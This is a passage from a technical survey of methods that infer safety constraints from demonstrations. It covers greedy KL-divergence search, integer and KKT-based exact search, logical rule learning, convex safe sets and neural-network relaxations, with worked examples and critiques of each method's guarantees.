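The last column of the table shows a problem with the stopping rule. The mass removed in each round never increases (0.6, then 0.15, then 0.15), but the fall in KL divergence is larger in the third round than in the second, because it depends on the share of the remaining mass that is removed. The second round removes 0.15 from the remaining 0.4, or 37.5 per cent, and the third removes 0.15 from the remaining 0.25, or 60 per cent. At a threshold of 0.5, which is within the range of 0.01 to 2 that Shah and colleagues describe as effective, the search would accept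 gravel and then stop, having inferred one false constraint and neither of the true ones. Under the learner's model, agents would take route 3 or route 6, both of which are forbidden, 75 per cent of the time.

A threshold of 0.1 is low enough for this example, but the same problem can arise at that threshold in others. For example, there might be twelve equally good routes, each with its own cell that the learner could forbid, and a demonstrator who always takes the same route because the other eleven are closed. Forbidding one of the eleven lowers the divergence by only 0.087, so the search stops with an empty set. If it had continued, the gains would have grown with every round, and the last would have been 0.69. The search finds no constraints even though the evidence for them is overwhelming, since ten demonstrations on the same route would have a probability of about 1 in 62 billion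 if all the routes were open.

### Tests on a grid and on people walking

In Scobee and Sastry's main test, an agent crosses the 9-by-9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and its reward is the negative of the distance it travels. They placed constraints on states, actions and features in the true environment and drew 100 demonstrations from the maximum entropy model of an agent that obeys those constraints. With a threshold of 0.1, the search selected a feature constraint, then an action constraint, then state constraints, and each one matched a real constraint.

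The search did not find the constraint that forbids moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from 100 demonstrations is unsurprising and forbidding it gains almost nothing. Missing this constraint hardly affects predictions about the same task, but it would matter if the goal were moved to the upper-left corner. The diagonal would then be one of the most useful moves, and the learner would treat it as safe. In the bridge example, the threshold correctly left the ford open because using it is rare under the nominal model. The threshold wrongly leaves the diagonal open here for the same reason, since the rule has no other information to distinguish the two cases.

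Scobee and Sastry also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging each result over ten independent draws. They report the false positive rate, the proportion of selected constraints that do not exist in the true environment. Lower thresholds produced more false positives because they let the search add constraints that improve the fit only slightly. Adding demonstrations reduced false positives and brought the model's predictions closer to the observed behaviour.

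With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the KL divergence could be very low while the false positive rate was high. A learner with only a few demonstrations can reproduce them closely by forbidding most of what they do not include. A low divergence is therefore poor evidence that the constraints are right, at least when there is little data. The false positive rate is also an incomplete measure of success, because it does not count real constraints that the search missed, such as the diagonal move.

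The grid is a favourable test in that the simulated demonstrators follow exactly the model of behaviour that the learner assumes, and the learner has their exact reward. In a second experiment, sixteen volunteers walked from a fixed start to a fixed goal around an obstacle on the floor, and Scobee and Sastry converted their recorded paths into moves on a grid of one-foot cells. They had no reward function, so they estimated one from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. This also deals with the problem of reward scale, because those recordings show how far people stray from the shortest path when nothing is in the way. The search could forbid only cells, since the learner had no other features and the people were free to move in any direction.

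The search correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It marked only some of the obstacle's cells, but these made the rest unlikely to be visited. It also marked three cells outside the obstacle. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle, but might also have marked more cells outside it.

The missing obstacle cells could be more dangerous than the three false ones. A robot that treated three squares of clear floor as forbidden would take a slightly longer path. Someone walking between the experiment's start and goal is unlikely to enter the unmarked obstacle cells, but a robot approaching from another side might. A user who wanted a map of the obstacle would need an assumption that the method doesn't make, such as that obstacles have no holes.

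### When actions have random outcomes

These results all rely on each action having a single outcome. In an appendix, Scobee and Sastry suggest how to impose constraints when outcomes are random. They assume that the people who supply demonstrations leave out any run that broke a constraint, even by accident. If an action leads with probability $p$ to a state that has no permitted actions, the learner deletes that outcome and divides the probabilities of the others by $1-p$. The adjusted model describes the selected runs rather than the real environment, so a planner that used it would underestimate the danger.

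McPherson and colleagues replaced the model of the agent instead. The older formula weights each trajectory by the exponential of its reward, even if the reward came from luck. Suppose an agent can decline a gamble for a reward of 0, or accept it and receive 4 with probability 0.1 and $-1$ otherwise. The gamble loses 0.5 on average. But its exponential weight averages 5.8, mostly because of the large payoff, compared with 1 for declining, so the older model predicts that agents will gamble 85 per cent of the time. If sensible agents declined, a learner using this model might infer that gambling was forbidden.

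Causal entropy avoids this by averaging over chance outcomes before taking the exponential. The gamble's weight becomes $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61, and the model expects agents to accept it 38 per cent of the time. For decisions with several steps, the calculation works backwards from the end:

$$Q_t(s,a) = R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\bigl[V_{t+1}(s')\bigr], \qquad V_t(s) = \log \sum_{a\ \text{permitted}} e^{Q_t(s,a)}.$$

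The agent takes action $a$ with probability $e^{Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)}$. In a deterministic environment, $V_t(s)$ is the logarithm of the earlier $Z_t(s)$, and the two models agree.

Randomness also makes it harder to forbid a state outright. On ice, a person may slide into any neighbouring cell by accident, so banning a cell completely could leave no legal move near it. McPherson and colleagues use chance constraints, which set a cap $\psi(x)$ on the probability that an action lands the agent in the dangerous state $x$. A cap of 0 forbids any risk of entering, and a cap of 1 has no effect.

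A lower cap never reduces the likelihood, so the learner chooses the lowest cap that permits every action in the demonstrations and leaves at least one action available in each state from which $x$ is reachable in one step. This cap equals the greatest risk of entering $x$ that the expert took, unless keeping an action available in every such state requires a higher one. McPherson and colleagues present this as a way to learn an expert's tolerance for risk, but an expert who never had a reason to go near $x$ will seem more cautious than one who did.

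To score all the candidates, the method carries one extra number for each of them through the same backward calculation. Let $F_t(s)$ be the ratio of $e^{V_t(s)}$ with the candidate constraint to its value without. It equals 1 at the end of the horizon, and before that

$$F_t(s) = \sum_{a\ \text{permitted}} \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \exp\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{s'}\bigl[\log F_{t+1}(s')\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the agent's policy before the learner adds the candidate, and the sum covers the actions that the candidate still permits. Adding the candidate multiplies the likelihood of each demonstration by $1/F_0$, evaluated at the starting state, so the learner picks the candidate with the smallest $F_0$. In a deterministic environment, $F_0$ is the probability that the nominal agent finishes without touching the constraint, and $1 - F_0$ is the mass removed. The cost grows with the size of the environment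 at the same rate as before, and the separate forward pass is no longer needed.

McPherson and colleagues cite the earlier bound in support of adding constraints one at a time, but the bound doesn't hold for this score. Suppose chance sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability. In the first room, constraints $a$ and $b$ close separate groups of routes, each with 45 per cent of the room's traffic. In the second, constraint $c$ closes routes with 46 per cent. Forbidding $a$ or $b$ alone gives $F_0 = \sqrt{0.55} = 0.742$, and forbidding $c$ gives $\sqrt{0.54} = 0.735$, so greedy search starts with $c$. Adding $a$ or $b$ then lowers $F_0$ to 0.545, whereas forbidding $a$ and $b$ together would have given $\sqrt{0.10} = 0.316$. Measured by $1 - F_0$, greedy search achieves 0.455 out of a possible 0.684, or 67 per cent, which is below the 75 per cent guaranteed for two constraints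 in a deterministic environment. The proof fails because the score no longer has diminishing returns. Forbidding $b$ lowers $F_0$ by 0.258 on its own but by 0.425 after $a$.

McPherson and colleagues generated 100 demonstrations on a grid with the same eight moves. Each move had a 10 per cent chance of going in one of the seven other directions, chosen at random. They fixed every cap at 0.25. An agent that aims at a neighbouring cell reaches it with probability 0.9, while an agent that aims elsewhere slips into it with probability about 0.014. The cap therefore stops an agent from aiming at a constrained cell but lets it pass beside one. Because every cap was fixed in advance, the experiment tests whether the method can find the constrained states and actions, but not how well it can estimate tolerance for risk.

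The first few constraints raised the likelihood sharply, and the gains fell off after the fourth. The fifth was also real, so a learner that stopped when the gains first fell off would have missed it. The sixth was false. The search marked a permitted cell on the edge of the area that the demonstrations covered, while real constraints remained further out. The nominal agent rarely travels far from that area, so constraints far out remove little probability mass. It is still expected to visit cells just beyond the edge sometimes, but no demonstration shows that those cells are permitted. Marking one of them as forbidden can therefore raise the likelihood more than marking a cell further away that really is forbidden.

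### Greedy search in recent work

Greedy search was still in use in 2026, when Shah and colleagues combined it with a KL threshold in a method for demonstrators who share constraints but have different preferences. The method still produces false positives in cells that nobody visited. Liu and colleagues also describe a 2023 method by Papadimitriou and Li that adds constraints greedily but scores them using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the solution of a constrained optimisation problem normally has to satisfy. It adds constraints to minimise how far the demonstrations are from satisfying these conditions.

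Other recent methods have replaced the greedy step. *ILCL* (2025) infers rules in temporal logic, a formal language that can express requirements about the order of events, such as visiting one place before another. It searches over formulas with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and changes them at random. Unlike greedy search, this can discard part of a rule that looked useful at first. *ILCL* repeatedly finds a formula that separates the demonstrations from a learned policy's behaviour, then trains a new policy that obeys the formula.

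*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a measure of uncertainty at every point, to information from the KKT conditions. It then chooses start and goal points for new demonstrations, to learn about regions where the estimates are still uncertain. Greedy search does not address this uncertainty, because choosing better among constraints cannot make up for having no demonstrations near those regions.

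Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, avoid searching over subsets. They consider teams of robots in which each robot has a safety filter, a program that changes an intended movement as little as possible to keep the robot clear of obstacles. A teammate that knows both the intended movement and the actual one can use the difference to work out where an obstacle is. For a circular obstacle of known radius, the direction of the correction gives the line on which the centre lies, and a quadratic equation with exactly one positive solution gives the distance along it. Under the paper's conditions, a single correction is enough to locate the obstacle, because its shape is fixed in advance and only the position of its centre is unknown.

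## Restricting the family of constraints and searching it exactly

Greedy search returns a single constraint set even when others explain the demonstrations equally well. In the example with seven routes, it forbade gravel, private land and marsh, although forbidding only the last two would have been enough. A more cautious learner would report that private land and marsh are forbidden, because both sets contain them, and leave gravel undecided.

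In exact search over a restricted family, the learner fixes in advance what form a constraint can take, finds all the constraints of that form that fit the evidence, and draws only the conclusions that hold under every one of them. This often leaves questions unresolved. If the true constraint doesn't have the assumed form, even the conclusions it does reach may be wrong.

### Cheaper trajectories as evidence

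Chou and colleagues developed this approach in 2018 for robots that move through continuous space. The learner knows the robot's dynamics, the limits on its controls and the cost of every trajectory (the negative of its reward). As on the 5-by-5 grid, any trajectory that has the same start and goal as an optimal demonstration but a lower cost must break the unknown constraint. The grid had few enough of these trajectories to list, but continuous space has infinitely many, so the learner has to sample them.

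The sampler treats a whole trajectory as one point. A trajectory of twenty steps with two control values each, for example, is a point in a 40-dimensional space. The trajectories with lower cost than the demonstration fill a region of that space. Hit-and-run sampling starts at a point inside the region, picks a random direction, jumps a random distance along it without leaving the region, and repeats. In the long run, the samples spread evenly over the region. If the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the region is an ellipsoid, and the sampler can solve a quadratic equation to find how far it can jump. Otherwise, it has to search along each line for points whose cost is still low enough, and it takes longer to cover the region.

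The sampler can find trajectories that differ from a demonstration in only a few places by varying a short segment and keeping the rest fixed. When costs add up along the path, a lower-cost segment lowers the cost of the whole trajectory.

The learner then divides the space into cells and gives each cell $z$ an unknown $O(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The evidence becomes two sets of conditions:

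$$\sum_{z \in \xi} O(z) = 0 \ \text{ for each demonstration } \xi, \qquad \sum_{z \in \xi'} O(z) \geq 1 \ \text{ for each cheaper trajectory } \xi'.$$

This is an integer program, a problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Solvers fix some of the unknowns, check whether any values of the rest could still lead to a solution, and if not, discard every combination that contains those fixed values. This can still take exponential time in the worst case, but the answer is exact when the solver finishes.

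### Testing one cell at a time

Chou and colleagues avoid listing every solution, since there can be exponentially many. For each unvisited cell, they add the condition that the cell is safe and use the solver to check whether any solution remains. If none does, every consistent constraint set contains the cell, so the cell is guaranteed unsafe. A grid with $G$ cells needs at most $G$ of these tests, and they can run in parallel. On the 5-by-5 grid, eight tests would be enough to find the six cells that all the surviving sets share.

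Suppose one lower-cost trajectory crosses cell A and otherwise stays in visited cells, while another crosses two unvisited cells, B and C. If A were safe, the first trajectory would have no unsafe cell, so A is guaranteed unsafe. B could be safe if C is unsafe, and C could be safe if B is unsafe, so both stay undecided.

On a plain grid, every test reduces to this pattern. To test a cell, the learner can mark it safe and every other unvisited cell unsafe. If that assignment still breaks a condition, some lower-cost trajectory must pass through the tested cell and otherwise only through visited cells. The learner could therefore find the guaranteed-unsafe cells by inspecting each sampled trajectory, without a solver. It needs the solver when it prefers some consistent sets to others or limits their shape.

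On a plain grid, no unvisited cell can be guaranteed safe, because the constraint set that forbids every unvisited cell always fits the recorded moves. A robot that enters only guaranteed-safe cells is therefore limited to recombining those moves, while a robot that avoids only guaranteed-unsafe cells may drive into an undecided cell that is dangerous.

Chou and colleagues choose among the consistent sets by penalising neighbouring cells with different labels, so that the solver returns the set with the smoothest outline. They also describe a version in which $O(z)$ can take any value between 0 and 1, read as the probability that the cell is unsafe. Neither version carries a guarantee, since each picks one answer from many that fit.

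### Simulated robots and a human driver

The smoothness penalty worked well in simulation. With simple two-dimensional motion, the solver recovered a U-shaped unsafe region without error after 11.5 minutes of sampling and 3 minutes of solving. Results were similar for two separate obstacles and a robot with momentum, and the error was close to zero for a car with a limited turning rate. The guaranteed-unsafe cells covered much less of the true regions, partly because a path-length cost reveals little about long straight edges. All of these obstacles were solid blocks, which suits a penalty that favours smooth outlines.

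In the car experiment, the method also marked some safe cells as guaranteed unsafe. The car moves continuously, but the program checks its position only at chosen moments, so a lower-cost trajectory can clip the real obstacle between two of those moments and then cross a safe cell that no demonstration visited. If all its other recorded positions are in visited cells, the program marks the safe cell as unsafe. Chou and colleagues proved that the guarantee holds if every cell is wholly safe or wholly unsafe and the program checks at least one position in each cell that the trajectory crosses. Without the second condition, a wrongly marked cell can lie as far from the obstacle as the system could travel during the longest sampled segment. In practice, the errors were smaller than this bound, and further demonstrations through the wrongly marked cells removed them.

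In one experiment, people steered a simulated car around a box and between trees. Human drivers are not optimal, so a trajectory with a slightly lower cost than the demonstration might still be safe. Chou and colleagues therefore treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its cost was below 90 per cent of the demonstration's. Above that, the probability of being unsafe fell linearly to zero as the cost approached the demonstration's, so it was one half at 95 per cent. The error was the highest in any of their experiments. If a driver's cost were more than about 11 per cent above the lowest possible for a safe trajectory, the rule would also label some safe trajectories certainly unsafe.

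The cells can also be ranges of a quantity such as slope. In another simulation, a robot crossing hills would slip where the slope exceeded 0.05. Chou and colleagues divided slope into cells 0.005 wide and recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration. Exact recovery was possible because the true limit happened to fall on a boundary between two cells, whereas a limit of 0.052 would have fallen inside one.

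### Boxes in place of cells

Slope is a single number, so a few dozen cells cover it. Each extra dimension multiplies the number of cells by the number of divisions along its axis, and each extra cell doubles the number of possible unsafe sets. A box with sides parallel to the axes is defined by just a lower and an upper limit in each dimension.

| Dimensions | Cells, with ten divisions per axis | Possible unsafe sets of cells | Numbers that define one box |
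|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,024 | 2 |
| 2 | 100 | about 10³⁰ | 4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | 6 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ | 12 |

*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaces the cells with shapes of this kind. The unknowns are the parameters of the shape, such as the limits $l_i$ and $u_i$ of a box. Every demonstrated state must lie outside the box, and every trajectory that achieves a better objective value than the demonstration must have at least one state inside it.

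Being outside a box means being beyond at least one of its faces, and the program has to choose which. For each face, it has a switch $b$ that is 0 or 1. For the upper face in dimension $i$, the condition on a demonstrated state $k$ is

$$k_i > u_i - M(1-b),$$

where $M$ is a number larger than any distance in the problem. If $b = 1$, the state must lie beyond the face. If $b = 0$, the condition is so loose that it has no effect. The program requires at least one switch per demonstrated state to be on. Similar switches choose which state of each cheaper trajectory is inside the box. Because some unknowns are whole numbers and others are not, this is a mixed-integer program.

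The learner can test any point by forcing it to be safe and then unsafe. If no box fits when the point is forced to be safe, the point is guaranteed unsafe, and vice versa. If boxes fit in both cases, the point's status is undetermined. A related program finds the largest cube around a point for which the same guarantee holds, so the learner can certify whole volumes.

Assuming a shape for the unsafe region lets the learner infer more from the same evidence. Suppose the region is a single interval on a line, the learner has established that positions 3 and 7 are unsafe, and a demonstration visited position 2. The learner can then classify positions 5 and 1, though no trajectory has visited either. Position 5 must be unsafe, because an interval that contains 3 and 7 contains everything between them. Position 1 must be safe, because an interval that contained both 1 and 3 would also contain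 2.

But if there is a second unsafe interval from 0 to 1, the learner has certified an unsafe position as safe. The evidence does not reveal this error, since a single interval fits all of it. A learner that allowed for two intervals would leave position 1 unclassified, and also position 5, since 3 and 7 might belong to different intervals.

The same happens with boxes when the learner doesn't know how many it needs. Chou and colleagues start with one and add another whenever the program has no solution. They proved that the guarantees hold if the learner uses at least the true number of boxes but can fail if it uses fewer, although every inferred box still touches the real unsafe region. The data can't put an upper limit on the number, because part of the constraint may lie where no demonstration has come near. A user who can supply a generous limit keeps the guarantees but may learn little.

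This effect appeared in practice with a U-shaped region, which takes three boxes to represent. The accuracy of the guaranteed regions fell after the second demonstration, when the learner was covering the U with two boxes, and recovered when it used three. With all six demonstrations, the program found the U exactly. For a diagonal bar, which no finite number of such boxes can match exactly, the learner used three boxes after one demonstration and six boxes after four demonstrations. Its estimate of the bar was good but not perfect, and a neural network trained on the same trajectories was about as accurate.

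The boxes had a clearer advantage in higher dimensions. In one test, the hand of a seven-jointed robot arm had to stay within limits on three position coordinates and three angles. The learner recovered these limits almost exactly from seven computed demonstrations. From five that a person recorded in virtual reality, it came close but marked slightly too much as unsafe. It also recovered limits on a quadrotor's rates of rotation and a forbidden area for a block pushed by a robot arm, using two demonstrations for each. The neural network did worse on these tasks, where strict dynamics left it fewer trajectories that outperformed the demonstrations to train on. However, Chou and colleagues chose the demonstrations to be informative, and in these three tasks they told the learner in advance that the constraint was a box. The number of switches also grows with the number of trajectories, so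 large datasets slow the program down.

### Reading constraints from the KKT conditions

Sampling trajectories that score better than the demonstration on the task objective takes time, and it assumes the demonstrator found something close to the best trajectory overall. A driver who goes around the left side of a building may have chosen the best path on that side and overlooked a shorter, safe one on the right. The sampler would label the shorter path unsafe because it scores better than the driver's.

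The KKT conditions require only that no small change would have improved the trajectory. Suppose a demonstrator minimises a cost $J(\xi)$ subject to a constraint $g_\theta(\xi) \leq 0$, where $\theta$ is unknown. With no constraint in the way, the slope of the cost at the chosen point must be zero, since otherwise a small step downhill would help. If the slope is not zero, something must be blocking the step. The KKT conditions express this with a multiplier $\lambda$, which measures how hard the constraint pushes back:

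1. The demonstration respects the constraint: $g_\theta(\xi) \leq 0$.
2. The constraint can push only towards the permitted side: $\lambda \geq 0$.
3. A constraint pushes only where the demonstration touches it: $\lambda\, g_\theta(\xi) = 0$.
4. The push balances the slope of the cost: $\nabla J(\xi) + \lambda \nabla g_\theta(\xi) = 0$.

For example, suppose a robot on a rail minimises $(x-3)^2$, so it would stop at position 3 if nothing blocked it, but an invisible barrier keeps it at or below position $b$. Then $g = x - b$, and the fourth condition becomes $2(x-3) + \lambda = 0$. If the robot stops at 2, then $\lambda = 2$. Since $\lambda$ is not zero, the third condition implies that the robot is touching the barrier, so this single observation shows that $b = 2$. If the robot stops at 3, then $\lambda = 0$ and the barrier could be anywhere from 3 upwards. If it stops at 4, then $\lambda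 = -2$, which violates the second condition, so no barrier of this kind explains the behaviour.

Unlike a planner, which finds a trajectory under a known constraint, the learner is given the trajectory and solves for $\theta$ and $\lambda$. The third condition multiplies these two unknowns together, but it only requires that either $\lambda = 0$ or $g_\theta = 0$. A binary variable $q$ encodes this choice through $\lambda \leq Mq$ and $g_\theta \geq -M(1-q)$. With one such variable for each constraint at each time step, the conditions become a mixed-integer program, which is linear if $\theta$ only shifts the boundary, as $b$ does. Known constraints and the dynamics have their own multipliers.

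If $\theta$ also changes the direction of the boundary, the fourth condition contains a product that a switch cannot remove. For straight boundaries, Papadimitriou and Li (2023) avoid the mixed-integer program in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*. They measure how far the demonstrations are from meeting the third and fourth conditions, then alternate between finding the best multipliers for a given boundary and the best boundary for given multipliers. Each step is an ordinary least-squares problem. Unlike an exact search, this process can settle on an answer that isn't the best overall.

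Papadimitriou and Li compared their method with an earlier one by Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), which uses the KKT conditions to certify regions as safe. With ten demonstrations of a two-dimensional task, the earlier method certified only rectangles around the recorded paths. Papadimitriou and Li's method recovered most of the safe region and wrongly included about as small a share of the unsafe region. The difference may be partly because they queried the earlier method at only ten points. Their method also looks for a best-fitting boundary, which gives a larger region than the one on which all fitting boundaries agree, but without a guarantee that it is safe.

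### KKT methods in 2025 and 2026

Most of these methods need exact states and equations of motion. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from video with depth instead. Vision models pick out a few points on each object and track them through the video, and a neural network learns how the points move. The learner considers two kinds of constraint, a minimum distance between a point and an object's centre and a limit on how far a pair of points may tilt. Only the thresholds are unknown, so the KKT conditions give a convenient form of mixed-integer program. Because of tracking errors and imperfect demonstrators, no thresholds satisfy the conditions exactly, so the program minimises the mismatch. Afterwards the learner drops candidate constraints that never affected the demonstrations.

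In simulation, a car that planned with the learned clearance avoided the obstacle in all 1,000 trials, and so did a robot arm carrying a cup. With a rope, which is harder to model, the success rate was 92 per cent. Qiu and colleagues also ran five or six trials per task on real robots, all of them safe. Some of their comparisons could mislead. A competing method called K-VIL kept the learned clearance in only 18 per cent of the car trials but avoided the obstacle in 99.7 per cent, so in most of its failures the car passed closer to the obstacle than the demonstrator had but did not hit it.

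Solving the program took at most about two seconds in tests with up to 50 points and 50 object centres, although the worst case remains exponential. Errors in perception mattered more than solving time. When Qiu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate, the error in the inferred clearance was about 1.5 cm, and at 0.20 it was 19 cm. They derived a bound on such errors that a planner can add as a safety margin. For the rope, adding the margin raised the clearance from 38.0 to 39.3 cm, but three constants in the calculation were illustrative because the rope's exact dynamics were unavailable.

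If the true constraint is neither a distance nor a tilt, the program still returns the thresholds with the smallest mismatch. A large mismatch might alert the user, but a wrong description can have a mismatch almost as small as the right one's. When Qiu and colleagues used the program to choose between three descriptions of how to tie a knot, it chose correctly, but the right description's mismatch was less than 1 per cent below the next lowest.

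The 2025 Gaussian-process method described in the previous section also uses the KKT conditions but doesn't restrict constraints to a particular shape, such as a box.

### A library of candidate safe sets

A family of constraints can also be a short list. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) learns from a person who supervises several robots and steps in when one seems about to hit an obstacle. The timing of the intervention depends on how sharply the person believes the robots can turn. A robot that turns slowly has to begin its turn early, so the region in which a collision looks unavoidable extends further from the obstacle.

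McPherson and colleagues compute a library of value functions $V_i(x)$ in advance, one for each of several turning rates. Each value is, in effect, the closest a robot starting from state $x$ would come to the obstacle if it steered as well as possible against the worst disturbances. A supervisor who expects the robots to behave as $V_i$ describes should step in at roughly the same value of $V_i$ each time. The learner therefore evaluates each $V_i$ at every intervention, fits a normal distribution to the results, and selects the entry with the highest likelihood, which is the one with the least spread. For example, it prefers an entry that gives three interventions values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 to one that gives them values of 0.3, 1.0 and 1.7. It searches the library exactly by scoring each entry once.

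In a user study, robots that stayed within the learned safe set caused significantly fewer unnecessary interventions than robots with a standard safety controller ($p = 0.0328$).

Some entry in the library always fits best, even if no entry resembles what the supervisor believes. To limit the harm from a poor match, McPherson and colleagues include only entries that forbid every state that is unsafe under the robots' true dynamics. A poor match then leaves the robots too cautious, or the supervisor still stepping in needlessly, but it does not lead a robot to treat an unsafe state as safe. The designers can filter the library this way because they know the true dynamics and want to learn only the supervisor's beliefs. A learner that doesn't know which states are unsafe cannot do the same.

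### Logical rules ordered by strictness

No set of forbidden cells can express a rule about the order of events. In an example from *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017), a robot on a grid has to reach a recharging tile without touching lava. If it steps in water, it must also visit a drying tile before it recharges, so whether it may enter the recharging tile depends on where it has been.

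Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define a rule as the set of trajectories that satisfy it, and use a small grammar of logical formulas to generate candidates. They score each one by comparing the fraction $p$ of demonstrations that satisfy the rule with the probability $q$ that random actions would satisfy it:

$$\text{score} = p \log \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \log \frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

with a score of zero if $p$ is below $q$. If every demonstration satisfies the rule, the score is $-\log q$. This is the same as the fall in KL divergence that greedy search uses, for a nominal agent that ignores reward. A rule scores well if the demonstrations satisfy it and random behaviour seldom would.

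Computing $q$ is the slow part, and the ordering of the rules lets the learner avoid most of it. If every trajectory that satisfies rule A also satisfies rule B, random actions cannot satisfy A more often than B. So if the same number of demonstrations satisfy both, A scores at least as high, and the learner can skip B without computing its $q$. The search works from the strictest rules towards looser ones, and computes $q$ for a rule only when that rule accepts more demonstrations than each of the slightly stricter rules directly before it.

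The grammar generated 930 candidates for the recharging task. The robot already had the requirements to recharge and avoid lava, and five demonstrations were meant to teach it about drying off. The search computed $q$ for 172 of the candidates, took about 95 seconds and returned exactly the intended rule.

Because the score favours strictness, a rule that permitted only the five recorded trajectories would have outscored the one the search returned. The learner avoids this trivial answer only because the grammar cannot express it, so the grammar serves the same purpose as a penalty on size in other methods. But the grammar can also exclude the correct rule. Without a symbol for drying tiles, no candidate could have expressed that rule, and the search would still have returned the highest-scoring formula.

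### Convex safe sets

Lindner and colleagues restrict soft constraints and certify what is safe instead of what is unsafe. They assume each cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as speeding or driving close to another car. The weights and budgets are unknown. The learner summarises a policy $\pi$ by a vector $\mathbf{f}(\pi)$ of its expected discounted total for each feature, so each constraint limits a weighted sum of the vector's entries.

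Suppose one safe driver has a total of 2 for closeness and 0 for speeding, and another has 0 for closeness and 4 for speeding. A driver who tossed a coin before each trip and copied one of them would average 1 and 2. Whatever the weights are, if both drivers are within the budget, so is their average. The same holds for any weighted average of the demonstrators, so the learner can treat as safe every policy in

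$$\mathcal{S} = \Bigl\{\pi : \mathbf{f}(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbf{f}(\pi_i),\ \ w_i \geq 0,\ \ \sum_i w_i = 1\Bigr\},$$

where $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ are the demonstrators' policies. Geometrically, this is the convex hull of the demonstrations, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Lindner and colleagues proved that no larger set could carry the same guarantee, because for any policy outside the hull there are constraints that fit the demonstrations and forbid it. The guarantee needs safe demonstrators but not optimal ones, and it doesn't require the learner to know their rewards.

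In 10-by-10 grid environments with limits on visits to certain cells, the method always returned safe policies, even when Lindner and colleagues changed the goals or the dynamics after learning. It also produced safe driving at a simulated crossroads, even when it had learned among cautious drivers and was then tested among aggressive ones. But it needed around 200 demonstrations to achieve high rewards. With fewer, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside the hull, and the car stopped before the crossroads. The number of corners of the true safe set can grow roughly as $n^{d/2}$ for $n$ constraints and $d$ features, and the bound on the number of demonstrations grows with it.

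The guarantee fails if the features leave out something that matters. Suppose drivers may use either lane but must not change lanes during a trip, and the features record only the time spent in each lane. One demonstrator always keeps left and another always keeps right. The hull then contains a policy that breaks the rule by spending half of every trip in each lane. Adding a feature that counts lane changes would fix this, because neither demonstrator changes lanes, so no policy in the hull could either.

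## Training a constraint function in place of searching over sets

Exact search requires a designer to decide in advance what form a constraint can take, such as a box, a formula or a weighted sum of features. This is hard to do well for a complicated robot, and dividing the space into cells is infeasible. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot in the experiments of Anwar and colleagues, has 113 numbers describing its state and 8 describing its action. Dividing the range of each number into ten would give $10^{121}$ cells.

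Anwar and colleagues train a function that scores any state-action pair, instead of comparing sets. The function is a small neural network, with two layers of 40 units for Ant, and its weights can take any value, so gradient descent can improve them. This is called a continuous relaxation, because unknowns that had to be 0 or 1 can now take any value in between. The method appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021, and much of the later work builds on it or reacts against it.

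### From an indicator to a score

Anwar and colleagues replace the 0/1 indicator in the likelihood with a classifier $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. A score near 1 means allowed and a score near 0 means forbidden. A trajectory's score $\zeta_\theta(\xi)$ is the product of the scores of its steps. With $\beta$ folded into the reward, the average log-likelihood of $N$ demonstrations is

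$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} \bigl[R(\xi) + \log \zeta_\theta(\xi)\bigr] - \log Z_\theta, \qquad Z_\theta = \sum_{\xi} e^{R(\xi)}\, \zeta_\theta(\xi).$$

In continuous spaces the sum in $Z_\theta$ is an integral, and nobody can compute it. But gradient descent needs only its slope. Since $\nabla \zeta = \zeta\, \nabla \log \zeta$,

$$\nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta = \sum_{\xi} \frac{e^{R(\xi)}\, \zeta_\theta(\xi)}{Z_\theta}\, \nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\xi).$$

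The fraction is the probability that an agent under the current scores follows $\xi$, so the whole expression is an average over that agent's behaviour. The rewards of the demonstrations don't depend on $\theta$ and drop out, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} \nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\xi) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\xi)\bigr].$$

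The first term raises the scores of what the demonstrators did, and the second lowers the scores of what the agent would do. The learner can estimate the second term by training an agent and recording its behaviour, so it doesn't need a model of the dynamics.

In the three-route example, suppose each route has its own score and all the scores start equal. The slope for each log-score is the share of demonstrators who use the route minus the share of agents who would. The slope is $-0.876$ for the lower bridge, $+0.882$ for the upper bridge and $-0.006$ for the ford, so the lower bridge's score falls about 148 times as fast as the ford's. Once the lower bridge is closed, the agent uses the ford 4.7 per cent of the time, and the ford's negative slope becomes eight times as steep. With enough training, this method reaches the same trivial answer as the search over sets.

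### A penalty on forbidding too much

To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues subtract a penalty

$$\delta \sum_{\xi} \bigl(1 - \zeta_\theta(\xi)\bigr)$$

over both the demonstrated and the generated trajectories, with $\delta$ at 0.5 or 0.6 in their experiments. They describe it as favouring the smallest number of constraints that explains the data.

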